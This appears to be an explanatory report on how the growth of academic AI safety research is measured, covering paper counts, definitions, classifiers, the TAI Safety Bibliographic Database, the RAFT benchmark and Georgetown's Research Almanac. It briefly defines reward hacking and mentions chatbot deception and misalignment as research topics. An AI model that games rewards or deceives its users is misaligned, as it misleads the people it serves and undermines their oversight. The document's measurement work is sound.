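# Measuring the growth of academic AI safety research through papers, workshops, PhD funding and faculty hiring

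## What is counted as academic uptake of AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into five technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

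Academic uptake is the extent to which a subject has become part of universities and their usual publication venues, degrees and posts. The usual account is that universities took up AI safety slowly until about 2022 and much faster after that. The evidence is counts of papers, workshops, PhD fellowships and professorships. Every count depends on how AI safety is defined, and changing the definition can change the result considerably.

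Funders and policymakers use these figures. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and calls for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving, a private donor, and expects about $1 billion from it in 2026. A donor giving that much has reason to ask how many trained researchers there are to fund. Governments also fund the field. A British government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a consortium with up to £15 million for foundational research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions.

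Forecasters need a growth rate more than a total. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argue that a year of delay is most valuable just before very powerful AI arrives, partly because the number of alignment researchers grows each year. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes a related argument that the safety field will have had more years to grow if such AI arrives later. How much the field would gain from an extra year depends on how fast it is growing.

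No official statistic measures this uptake. arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers, has no category for AI safety. Its *Category Taxonomy* puts robustness, explanation and fairness inside general machine learning, security alongside cryptography, and computer ethics under "Computers and Society", so safety papers are scattered among far more papers on other subjects. The US education department's codes for degree subjects include artificial intelligence but not AI safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the field also has no authoritative journal whose contents could represent it. The observatory's staff therefore had to write a definition before they could produce a number.

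### Two senses of AI safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety means research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the broad sense, AI safety means research on making any AI system work as intended without harmful side effects, which includes work on robustness (whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or hostile), explainability and bias. The broad sense follows Georgetown's written definition. The narrow sense is close to the definition that *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used to sort conference papers into four classes.

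Four imaginary papers show how much the two senses differ. The first describes an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which changing a few pixels makes the program mistake a stop sign for something else. The second examines a language model's internal features, the patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts. The third audits a hiring tool to see whether it rejects equally qualified women more often than men. The fourth presents a method for detecting when a chatbot is deceiving its user.

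| Sample paper | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack on an image classifier | In (robustness) | Out (reliability of a specialized vision model) |
| Internal features of a language model | In (explainability) | In (interpretability) |
| Fairness audit of a hiring tool | In (bias) | Out (ethics) |
| Detecting deception in a chatbot | In (monitoring and alignment) | In (deception) |

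All four papers are safety research in the broad sense, but only two are in the narrow sense. Small changes would change how some of them are classified. Under the scope rules Silva applied, the same adversarial attack counts as safety research if its target is a large language model. The study of internal features would count even in a toy model, as long as it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason. But an explanation written for a rejected job applicant belongs to ethics. Research on bias in a language model also belongs to ethics unless the authors treat the bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for example by testing the filters that block harmful output.

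*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead reserves "safety" for unintended harm in settings without an attacker, which would classify the first sample paper as security. Some work that is safety in the narrow sense also falls outside the broad one. The Emerging Technology Observatory usually leaves out research agendas and much policy work, while Silva includes governance and strategy within safety. On a strict reading, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might not qualify for the broad count, since its main contribution was an agenda.

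People who disagree about how to define AI safety also disagree about who belongs in the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a topic part of it. They argue that any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count, including work on bias and privacy, because a field's boundaries affect which researchers work together and which ones politicians treat as experts. Opponents of such a broad definition fear that it will dilute the field. One person quoted in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* guessed that a rival faction was broadening the term to end work on preventing human extinction. Silva deliberately used the narrow definition because it governs company safety policies, then criticized it for leaving out racial harm.

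Researchers can count safety papers without settling that argument, but they have to state their definition, which greatly affects the result. Silva put safety at 6.4% of the papers that ten conferences accepted in 2025. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, reports about 12% for the same year at an overlapping set of conferences, using a scheme in which "information hazards" were the largest group.

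Keeping a definition fixed from year to year is hard because topics move out of the field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, was once a topic for safety researchers, but chatbot makers now use it routinely. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method becoming standard practice. If all 1,777 are counted as safety research, the field appears to grow rapidly, but much of that growth is ordinary model training. Dropping the topic partway through the series would make the field appear to shrink.

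### Where machine-learning research appears

A machine-learning paper often goes through several stages. The authors post a preprint, a manuscript that no referee has yet approved. They may present an early version at a workshop, a one- or two-day meeting that runs alongside a conference, with lighter review and often no formal proceedings. Most want a place in the main track, the peer-reviewed papers that a conference accepts into its proceedings. The three leading general conferences are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Several referees read each main-track submission to these conferences, and the organizers reject most of them. Some authors later write a longer journal version, but many don't.

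In machine learning, as in much of computer science, researchers publish their main results as conference papers. In most other sciences, the main publication is a journal article, and a conference talk previews it. Conferences have fixed deadlines and accept or reject papers within a few months, while journals can take a year or more, which is a long time in a field whose methods change so fast. Hiring committees adjusted to where the good papers were, and a main-track NeurIPS paper now helps a young researcher's career roughly as much as an article in a leading journal helps a young biologist's.

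Most counts of safety papers start from the main tracks of conferences. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they are not refereed and many also appear as conference papers, so the same work would be counted twice. Silva left out workshops and journals as well. These exclusions can leave out most of the work on some subjects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Of the 112 studies in the review, 40 were journal articles, 35 were preprints and only 31 were conference papers, so a count restricted to conferences would have missed nearly three-quarters of them. The loss is probably smaller for subjects such as interpretability, since safety cases come from an older engineering tradition with its own journals.

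The choice of venue also affects dates. Bengio and colleagues posted their paper in 2023, and the journal *Science* published it in May 2024, so a count of preprints and a count of journal articles would put it in different years. Company researchers publish at the same conferences as professors, so a rise in safety papers at NeurIPS might come from either group. Learning what universities themselves have done also requires looking at whom they train and hire.

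### From PhD to tenure

An academic career in computer science usually begins with a PhD, which takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Britain. The money may come from the university, from the supervising professor's research grants or from a fellowship that an outside body awards to the student. The source matters for a new field because a student paid from a professor's grant generally works on that grant's subject, whereas a student with a fellowship has more freedom to choose.

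Some graduates then spend one to three years as postdoctoral researchers, and others apply for professorships straight away. In the American system the first such position is a tenure-track post, normally with the title of assistant professor. After about six years the university reviews the holder's publications and teaching and consults outside experts. Those who pass receive tenure, a permanent position that the university can end only in exceptional circumstances, and the rest normally have to leave. British universities use other titles and tend to confirm new lecturers after a shorter probation.

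These steps make hiring a slow indicator. A student who started an American PhD in 2022 would finish in 2027 or 2028 and, even without a postdoctoral post, would come up for tenure in about 2033 or 2034. Most assistant professors hired in 2024 therefore chose their PhD subject well before 2022. An established professor can turn to AI safety within months, which will show up in the papers but not in the number of posts. But a tenure-track hire is stronger evidence of a university's commitment, since the department is committing a post to the subject for years and the new professor will train students in it.

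### Count, share and growth rate

A count is the number of safety papers (or workshops, or posts) in a given year. The safety share is the fraction of all papers in the same venue and year that are safety papers. The two can give opposite impressions. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* acknowledged that 30,000 safety papers in five years sounds like a lot for such a young technology, while the 1–3% that Bengio and colleagues cited sounds like very little. Both figures can be correct if the total literature is large enough.

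The growth rate is the change over a period divided by the starting value. If *g* is the total growth over *n* years, written as a decimal, the equivalent yearly rate is

(1 + *g*)^(1/*n*) − 1

*Brainrot*, for example, counted about 600 safety papers in 2022 and just over 2,000 in 2025, so total growth was about 233%, or *g* = 2.33. Over three years, the annual growth rate was 3.33^(1/3) − 1 = 0.49, or 49%. A common mistake is to divide 233% by three, which gives 78%. This is far too high because each year's growth builds on the last. Another is to set *n* to four because the data cover four calendar years, which lowers the answer to 35%.

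The share in the same data rose from 9% to 12%, an increase of one-third, or only 10% a year. Most of the growth in the count therefore came from the conferences getting bigger. The ten conferences that Silva covered accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic whose share stayed the same would have almost tripled its number of papers.

Modest differences in yearly growth rates become large over time. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a movement with close ties to AI safety, at 10–25% a year. Over ten years, a group would grow 2.6-fold at the lower rate and 9.3-fold at the higher. When the starting number is very small, the plain count is more informative than the percentage, since a university that goes from one safety professor to two has increased its safety faculty by 100%.

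### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

The literature is too large for anyone to read every paper, so researchers identify safety papers using keywords or a classifier (a trained model, or a language model given a written definition, that assigns each paper to a category). Both methods miss some safety papers and mislabel some other papers as safety.

Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, 50 of which are about safety. A keyword search finds 40 of those 50. It also picks up 38 of the other 950, perhaps because "alignment" can refer to lining up two medical images. In total, the search labels 78 papers as safety papers.

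Precision, the fraction of labeled papers that are about safety, is 40 out of 78, or 51%. Recall, the fraction of safety papers that the search found, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the fraction of papers on other subjects that the search wrongly labeled as safety papers, is 38 out of 950, or 4%. Because papers on other subjects outnumber safety papers by 19 to 1, even this 4% rate makes almost half of the labeled list wrong. Counting the labeled papers also gives a safety share of 7.8%, when the true share is 5%.

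The total can be correct even when the list is wrong. If the search had picked up only 10 unrelated papers, they would have offset the 10 it missed. The total would have been the correct 50, but one in five papers on the list would not have belonged there.

Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a broader search also returns more unrelated papers. To limit this, Silva had a language model keep doubtful papers on a first pass and examine them more closely on a second. Silva reasoned that the second pass could remove papers kept by mistake but could not recover ones already discarded.

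## A hand-picked bibliography of safety research, 2016 to 2020

The earliest careful count of safety papers is the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in December 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Riedel, a physicist, worked on the database in his spare time and paid Deibel $20 an hour from his own money. They wanted to help donors judge organizations by their research, and to give others a base for projects such as a regularly updated review of the field.

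The bibliography contains about 930 items, selected by hand from more than 1,500. It divides them into technical safety, such as alignment and robustness, and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and policy.

### The test of motive

Riedel and Deibel included a paper in the database only if it informed the problem of making transformative AI turn out well and was motivated by that problem. They excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. A paper did not have to mention the subject, because some researchers worked at institutions where doing so would have seemed too strange.

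The other conditions were looser. Papers had to be written for researchers and have some real content on safety. Any quality that arXiv would accept was enough, and peer review was not required. The bibliography excluded most articles on self-driving cars but included most of those on the foundations of decision theory for very general AI.

The two compilers asked about motive mainly because far too many papers are relevant to safety for them to list. These include the whole literature on adversarial examples, most of which comes from researchers interested in present-day reliability. The motive requirement makes the database stricter than the narrow sense of AI safety. A study of a language model's internal features is safety research in the narrow sense whatever its authors had in mind, but it would count here only if they were thinking about transformative AI. The database could therefore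 include one paper and exclude another with identical experiments.

Riedel and Deibel acknowledge that judging motive is subjective. Riedel later explained in a comment that "motivation" referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on transformative AI, not to an author's altruism. That seems to be a different test, because a promising topic may attract many researchers who have never thought about transformative AI. Their papers would pass the test in the comment but fail the original one.

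### Gathering papers and dividing credit

Riedel and Deibel began with 17 organizations that focused at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. Six were university centers, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. The rest included two companies, DeepMind and OpenAI, and nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They asked the organizations what they had published, and almost all replied. They also searched Google Scholar, emailed some authors and went through existing reviews and bibliographies, such as a yearly survey of alignment research by a writer called Larks.

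The pair aimed for near-complete coverage only of work these 17 organizations had produced since 2016 in formats meant for formal review, which came to about 360 items. They were much less systematic in collecting the other 570 or so, which were older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere.

A paper counted toward an organization if an author listed that organization as an affiliation or acknowledged funding from it. If several organizations qualified, each received an equal share of the paper and its citations, so a joint paper by CHAI and DeepMind added half a paper to each total. This avoids counting joint work twice, but it gives a minor partner as much credit as the group that did most of the research. The totals also understate some organizations' contributions, because MIRI had by then stopped publishing most of its research and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative did not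 require the researchers it supported to acknowledge its help.

### The apparent fall in 2020

The database contains 73 technical papers from safety organizations for 2019 and 50 for 2020, a fall of 32%. Across all organizations, the count fell from 92 to 82, or 11%. By subtraction, papers from outside the 17 safety organizations rose from 19 to 32. The number of meta-safety papers did not fall. The drop appeared at CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, the largest contributors, so a change of policy at one organization cannot explain it. Riedel and Deibel considered several possible causes and found none convincing.

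Late discovery is the most likely explanation for the drop in 2020. An organization can list a paper only after the researcher tells it about the work, and a review article can cite only what came out before it. Both delays affect the newest year most. Riedel and Deibel also published their analysis on December 22, about ten days after NeurIPS ended. Most of the drop was in conference papers, and some from 2020 may have been missing from the database or still listed as preprints.

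Suppose a field produces 80 papers in 2018 and grows by 20% a year, to 96 in 2019 and 115 in 2020. Someone compiling a list at the end of 2020 has found 95% of the 2018 papers, 85% of the 2019 papers and 60% of the 2020 papers. The list has 76, 82 and 69 papers for those years, so the field seems to have shrunk by about 15% in 2020, when it actually grew by 20%. In the next edition, the 2020 count will rise as the compiler finds the missing papers, and 2021 will look low instead.

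Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large but objected that it should have reduced the meta-safety papers too. The objection is weaker than it looks, because late discovery could have hidden part of a real increase in meta-safety work. CSET, one of the 17 organizations and mainly a policy group, opened only in 2019 and may have contributed to such an increase. The rise in papers from outside the 17 is harder to explain, since a main source for those was reviews, which are always out of date. Either that work grew quickly or the search for it was uneven. Riedel and Deibel thought the search was too noisy and left those papers out of most of their analysis.

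Redating has the opposite effect. The database lists a preprint under the year it first appeared, then changes the date to the year of publication once a journal or conference publishes it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision-theory paper by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 and moved to 2020 when it was published. The newest year therefore gains older papers and has not yet lost any of its own preprints to later years. Apart from blog posts, all of MIRI's 2020 entries in the database are older preprints redated in this way. Redating should have made 2020 look unusually productive, which makes the puzzle harder to explain.

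A third possibility is that researchers had moved to blog posts. The figures for web content are 125 for 2019 and 161 for 2020. These may count posts alone or posts and papers together, but the combined total rises either way. That fits a move to blogs, though a typical post contains less research than a typical paper, so 36 more posts would not make up for 23 fewer papers. Riedel also described the selection of web content as "pretty random". The database held 358 web items, nearly half of them from three forums, and a slightly more thorough search of one forum could have produced the whole increase.

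The pandemic seems an unlikely explanation for the drop, even though much of the drop was in conference papers. Meta-safety conference papers increased in the same year, and the big machine-learning conferences went ahead online. NeurIPS accepted more papers in 2020 than in 2019. Lockdowns may have slowed some research, but it is hard to see why they would have affected technical work but not governance work.

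The fall is therefore poor evidence that safety research shrank in 2020. Riedel and Deibel asked readers to trust the 2020 numbers even less than the earlier ones, and they chose not to compare individual organizations over time. Counting the 2020 papers again a few years later would largely settle whether the fall was real. They expected their coverage of that year to improve, but a reader who asked whether they would update the database got no public reply. Later studies use language models to classify every paper a conference accepted, and they mostly avoid incomplete coverage because the list of accepted papers is complete from the start.

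### University research that the database missed

Professors and PhD students outside the 17 organizations had no one to send Riedel and Deibel a list of their papers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, pointed this out in the comments on their post. The database included AugMix, a 2019 paper on robustness by Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student, and several co-authors. It left out another Hendrycks paper from the same year that had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the 2019 list. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought the bias most affected junior PhD students, whose work a measure of academic uptake most needs to capture.

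He also named work from Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon on verification, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Riedel added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, since they probably would have been written even without concern about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that about half of the DeepMind papers would then have to be removed too, because they covered nearly the same topics and some built directly on the Carnegie Mellon work. Riedel agreed that most of them should go.

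This exchange reveals a second bias, toward papers from safety organizations. When a paper does not state its purpose, the easiest clue to motive is the author's employer, so these papers are more likely to be included than similar ones from ordinary computer science departments. Riedel accepted that the rule could have this effect. He and Deibel had tried to find more papers by following citations and checking researchers' personal web pages, but this turned up too few new papers per hour, and neither of them had the technical background to know which citations were worth following.

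The database is therefore an incomplete measure of university research, and the extent of the gap changes over time. It covers a few specialized centers well but ordinary departments badly. Academic uptake would mean safety research spreading from the centers to the departments, and the near-complete part of the database would miss most of that growth. The increase from 19 to 32 papers outside the 17 organizations may be an early sign of this spread, but the search was too patchy to be sure.

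### The inclusion rule as a test for people and language models

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel co-authored, is a benchmark of 11 text classification tasks that people would normally give to a research assistant. One of the tasks was to apply the rule. Each person or system received it almost word for word, along with 50 labeled examples, and had to decide which other items were "TAI safety research". The full test set had 1,639 items, with Riedel and Deibel's own decisions as the answer key.

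The benchmark's score is based on F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The hypothetical keyword search described earlier, with 51% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of about 0.62. Alex and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the safety items and the other items, then averaged the two scores.

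| Labeler | Score |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | 0.344 |
| AdaBoost (decision trees using counts of words and phrases) | 0.556 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.605 |
| Crowd workers | 0.609 |
| GPT-2 | 0.612 |
| GPT-3 | 0.656 |

These scores are low. Always choosing the more common label scored 0.344, which implies that this label applied to about 52% of the items. With such an even split, a coin toss would score about 0.50. The crowd workers scored only 0.11 higher than that, even though Alex and colleagues had screened them on 20 practice items, let them search the internet and used the most common answer from five people. The workers labeled only 100 items, so the margin of error is roughly 0.10 either way, and GPT-3's lead over them could be due to chance.

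The crowd workers were not specialists, and Alex and colleagues attribute the result to the expertise the task requires. Their experiment shows that outsiders cannot apply the rule reliably, even with instructions and examples. It does not show whether two safety researchers would agree if they labeled the same papers separately. Riedel also said that he and Deibel had "undoubtedly" made mistakes, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly would not get a perfect score.

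Later systems scored higher. *RAFT* had tested GPT-3 by putting examples in its prompt. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) instead used the examples to train a small set of added parameters in a language model, a method called T-Few, and scored 0.736. *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2023) used a related method that also automates the wording of the prompt, and reached 0.742, which appears to be the highest published score on this task.

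A better score does not necessarily mean that a model is better at judging motive. The data included each item's web address and publication name, so a model could safely guess that a post on the AI Alignment Forum was safety research, whatever its argument. The 2023 method can also replace the two labels with words from the training texts. In one published example for this task, the words were "agent" and "learning", which describe subject matter rather than anyone's motive for writing a paper. This is only a hint, since the same method sorted product reviews well with the equally odd labels "mp3player" and "ipod".

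There seems to be no published score from a recent frontier model. *PETapter* (2024) reported that the leaderboard had been under maintenance for some time and that its own entry had never received a score. On the website of Ought, the nonprofit that ran the benchmark, the leaderboard appears with an error message. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023 and would probably score higher, but a high score would be hard to interpret because Riedel and Deibel's database has been free to download since 2020, and a newer model may have seen the answers during training.

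## Georgetown's count of safety articles across all journals and conferences

The Research Almanac, a set of online statistics from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers English-language research from any university, company or country. Riedel and Deibel's bibliography was nearly complete for 17 organizations but patchy for the rest. The observatory's staff have read only a tiny fraction of the articles. They rely on a classifier and use the broad sense of AI safety, so the Almanac counts tens of thousands of articles, compared with hundreds in the bibliography.

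### How the observatory built its classifier

The Almanac draws on a private database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory combines records from five sources, including arXiv and the free research index OpenAlex, and merges duplicates, so a preprint and its conference version normally count as one article. According to the observatory's *Documentation*, a merged article keeps its earliest year, which avoids the redating that complicated the bibliography. A first model, trained on arXiv subject tags, then identifies the AI articles among those from 2010 or later with an English title or abstract.

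To find safety articles, Georgetown staff gathered 2,806 articles that might be relevant, read their titles and abstracts, and marked each article as safety or not. Other Georgetown researchers independently labeled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.

A few thousand labels are not many for training a model, so the team used weak supervision, in which simple rules roughly label a larger set of articles. They added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles and divided the whole collection into 15% for writing the rules, 15% for checking the result and 70% for training. They wrote 83 rules, each of which could label an article or leave it unlabeled. Sixty-nine matched keywords, text patterns or date ranges, and the other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. The Emerging Technology Observatory kept only rules at least 74% precise.

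A rule might vote "safety" whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". A typical article received about five votes, and the rules contradicted each other on roughly one article in ten. Software combined the votes into a rough label for each article. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it over all the English-language AI articles in the database.

The extra training step lets the classifier pick up words that appear in safety articles but nobody thought to put in a rule. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) explains that Georgetown moved away from plain keyword searches partly because they can become outdated. The safety classifier still partly has this problem, since most of its rules are keyword rules. The observatory published its definition in June 2023, and its change log lists no later retraining of the safety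 classifier. Safety researchers have since adopted many new terms, and the classifier may miss some recent papers that use them.

Some of the rules also used the publication year. A rule that favored recent articles could have made the classifier more likely to count articles worded like recent papers, which would exaggerate growth. These two errors would bias measured growth in opposite directions, and no estimate of either has been published.

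### How accurate the labels are

On the articles set aside for checking, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If the same figures held everywhere, 1,000 articles labeled as safety research would include 731 correctly labeled ones, and the classifier would have missed another 185. The true total would be 916, so the count would be about 9% too high, even though more than a quarter of the labeled articles were not safety research. Aiken and colleagues report precision of 80% to 88% for Georgetown's classifiers for cybersecurity, language models and computer chips.

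The figures probably do not hold for AI articles in general, because the published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, compared with around 3% of all AI articles. Two people who each labeled a random 31% of the test articles as safety would agree 57% of the time, so the staff's 75% agreement is only moderate.

When safety articles are scarce, even a low false-positive rate can mean that a large share of the articles the classifier labels as safety are about something else. If it labels 3% of all AI articles as safety and wrongly labels 1% of the articles on other subjects, about two-thirds of its safety labels are correct. If it wrongly labels 2%, only about a third are correct. The false-positive rate on the test articles is about 13%. It must be far lower on ordinary AI articles, or the classifier would label many more of them as safety, but nobody seems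 to have measured it there. Checking a random sample of a few hundred articles that the classifier labeled as safety would give a much better estimate of precision than the published one.

### What the definition includes

The Emerging Technology Observatory counts work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment as safety research. It also counts work on monitoring AI systems, testing them where they are used, specifying their goals properly, training users and developers, and making systems that work well alongside people.

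An article counts only if it is mainly about the safe operation of an AI system. A short impact assessment in a paper about something else is not enough. An article on a new training method that makes models more accurate does not count, even though accuracy helps reliability. Articles on using AI to prevent crime do not count either, because the danger does not come from the AI system. The definition usually excludes privacy-preserving machine learning and surveys of researchers. It would probably include an article describing how to make a system follow utilitarian values, but not one arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI developers.

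The definition also excludes indirect harm. An article on how widespread use of AI might destabilize some governments would not count, although many people would call it AI safety. The definition therefore accepts a broad range of technical topics but is fairly strict about social and political ones.

### Three editions of the count

The Emerging Technology Observatory has published three editions of its count, each covering six years. The first appeared in *The state of global AI safety research* and the second in *Still a drop in the bucket*. The third came out in 2026.

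| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth, first to last year | Growth per year | Share of AI research | Share with a US author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 33% | 2% | 40% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | 33% | 2% | 30% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | about 160% (estimated from ten countries) | 21% | about 3% (calculated) | 21% |

The first yearly rate, for example, is 4.15^(1/5) − 1, or 33%.

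The 2019–2024 total comes from the country tables. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the world total. Dividing that count by that share, and doing the same for the other leading countries, gives a total between 55,000 and 57,500 after allowing for rounding. The same calculation for all AI research gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles, so safety articles make up about 3% of them.

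The growth figure for the third edition is much less certain because it assumes that each of the ten leading countries grew at a steady rate and leaves out the many articles from other countries or with no recorded affiliation. Growth seems to have slowed, but missing data may explain part of the slowdown. The observatory warns that its two most recent years may be materially incomplete, the same problem that made 2020 look weak in the bibliography.

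The countries differ enormously:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth per year | Growth in all AI articles | Safety share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 11% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 36% | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 19% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 17% | 48% | 3.2% |
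| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 74% | 212% | 1.2% |

India's growth rate is so high because it started with very few articles. If growth was steady, India published about 65 articles in 2019 and 1,000 in 2024. Indian articles average 13 citations each, compared with 48 for American ones, though newer articles have had less time to be cited. The Chinese count excludes articles published only in Chinese, so China's true output is higher.

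### Why the share appeared flat

The first two editions reported rapid growth in safety articles but an unchanged share of 2%. The Emerging Technology Observatory attributed the lack of change to growth in AI research as a whole, which explains only part of it. The observatory's *The state of global AI research* put the growth of all AI articles at 121% between 2017 and 2022, or 17% a year. Safety articles grew almost twice as fast, so their share must have risen.

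Between 2017 and 2022, the annual number of AI safety articles grew 4.15-fold and the number of all AI articles grew 2.21-fold, so safety's share of AI articles rose by 88%. If both grew steadily, the share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. The published 2% is an average over all six years, rounded to a whole number. The next edition kept five of those six years, so its average could not change much.

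Shares this small lose a lot of detail when rounded to whole percentages. In the first edition, 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles is 2.5%, and in the third the share is about 3.0%. The second edition's 2% is harder to explain, because 45,000 safety articles round to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles, 50% more than in the first edition. Dropping 2017 and adding 2023 could hardly have added 600,000 articles, so either the observatory had greatly increased its count of AI articles or the 2% was out of date.

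The country tables are evidence that safety makes up a rising share of AI research. Nine countries are in the top ten for both safety and AI as a whole, and in all nine, safety research grew faster than AI research overall. In Japan, safety articles grew by 130% while AI research grew by 14%. Safety is still small compared with other fields in the Almanac. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine and more than 130,000 on large language models for the same six years.

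The broad definition raises the share and probably slows its growth, because robustness, fairness and explainability were already widely studied in 2017 and the count therefore starts from a high base. For its first edition, the observatory looked for prominent, fast-growing clusters of safety research and highlighted data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on). None of these is mainly about controlling highly capable AI.

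Suppose a field publishes 1,000 safety papers, of which 50 are about safety in the narrow sense. Over five years the narrow papers increase tenfold to 500, while the other 950 double to 1,900. The total rises by 140% to 2,400, which hides the 900% growth in narrow papers. Something like this may have happened, since papers on safety in the narrow sense have increased much faster at the main machine-learning conferences. The Almanac is good evidence that research on making AI work reliably has spread around the world, but weak evidence of when universities took up the narrower subject.

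### The fall in the American share

The share of safety articles with an American author fell from 30% in the second edition to 21% in the third. The observatory changed its data between the two editions, so the drop may not mean that the United States was losing its lead.

In October 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory began using its own software to match authors to organizations and countries, instead of relying mainly on what its sources supplied. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but lowered some publication counts by correcting errors. At the same time, the observatory removed Web of Science, a commercial index, and lost about 7% of its publications. It found that the loss was fairly even across regions, so the removal probably had little effect on national shares.

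A change in research activity alone cannot explain the drop. Thirty percent of 45,000 is 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, but the next edition lists 11,829 for 2019–2024. The second period only replaces 2018 with 2024, so if the underlying data had not changed, American researchers would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, leaving almost none for 2024. In the third edition, however, American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024.

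The third edition's growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much the revision mattered. If American output grew steadily by 66% from 2019 to 2024, it was about 1,360 articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024. Replacing 2024 with 2018 in the third edition's total gives around 10,700 American articles for 2018–2023, a fifth fewer than the second edition counted for the same period. If world output grew by between 160% and 300% from 2019 to 2024, the American share for 2018–2023 would be 23–25% in the new data. About five to seven points of the nine-point fall would then come from the revision, and only two to four from newer research being less American. Steady growth is a crude assumption, but it would have to be badly wrong for the revision to account for less than half of the fall.

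The American share had already fallen from 40% to 30% before the new matching software was introduced. Between those editions, the world total rose by 15,000 articles and the American total by only about 1,500. Researchers elsewhere may have been catching up, but new articles often enter the database before their affiliations are recorded. Until then, they count toward the world total but not toward any country's, which lowers every country's share.

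Comparing growth rates within one edition is safer because the observatory treats all six years the same way. By that measure, American safety research is still growing, but more slowly than in any other leading country. The American lead is larger in quality, as measured by citations, than in quantity. In the third edition, American authors contributed to 30% of the most-cited tenth of safety articles, and Chinese authors to 16%.

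### Universities and companies

Universities produce most of the articles at the top of the list. These are the ten organizations with the most safety articles for 2019–2024, from the Emerging Technology Observatory:

| Organization | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 57 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 51 |
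| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 74 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84 |
| Google | 363 | 200 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 28 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 100 |

The ten companies with the most safety articles account for fewer than 1,800, or about 3% of the world total. Some of those articles also have university co-authors. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its company data explains that each organization on a paper gets full credit, whereas organizations in the bibliography split it. Adding up organizations' totals therefore counts joint papers more than once.

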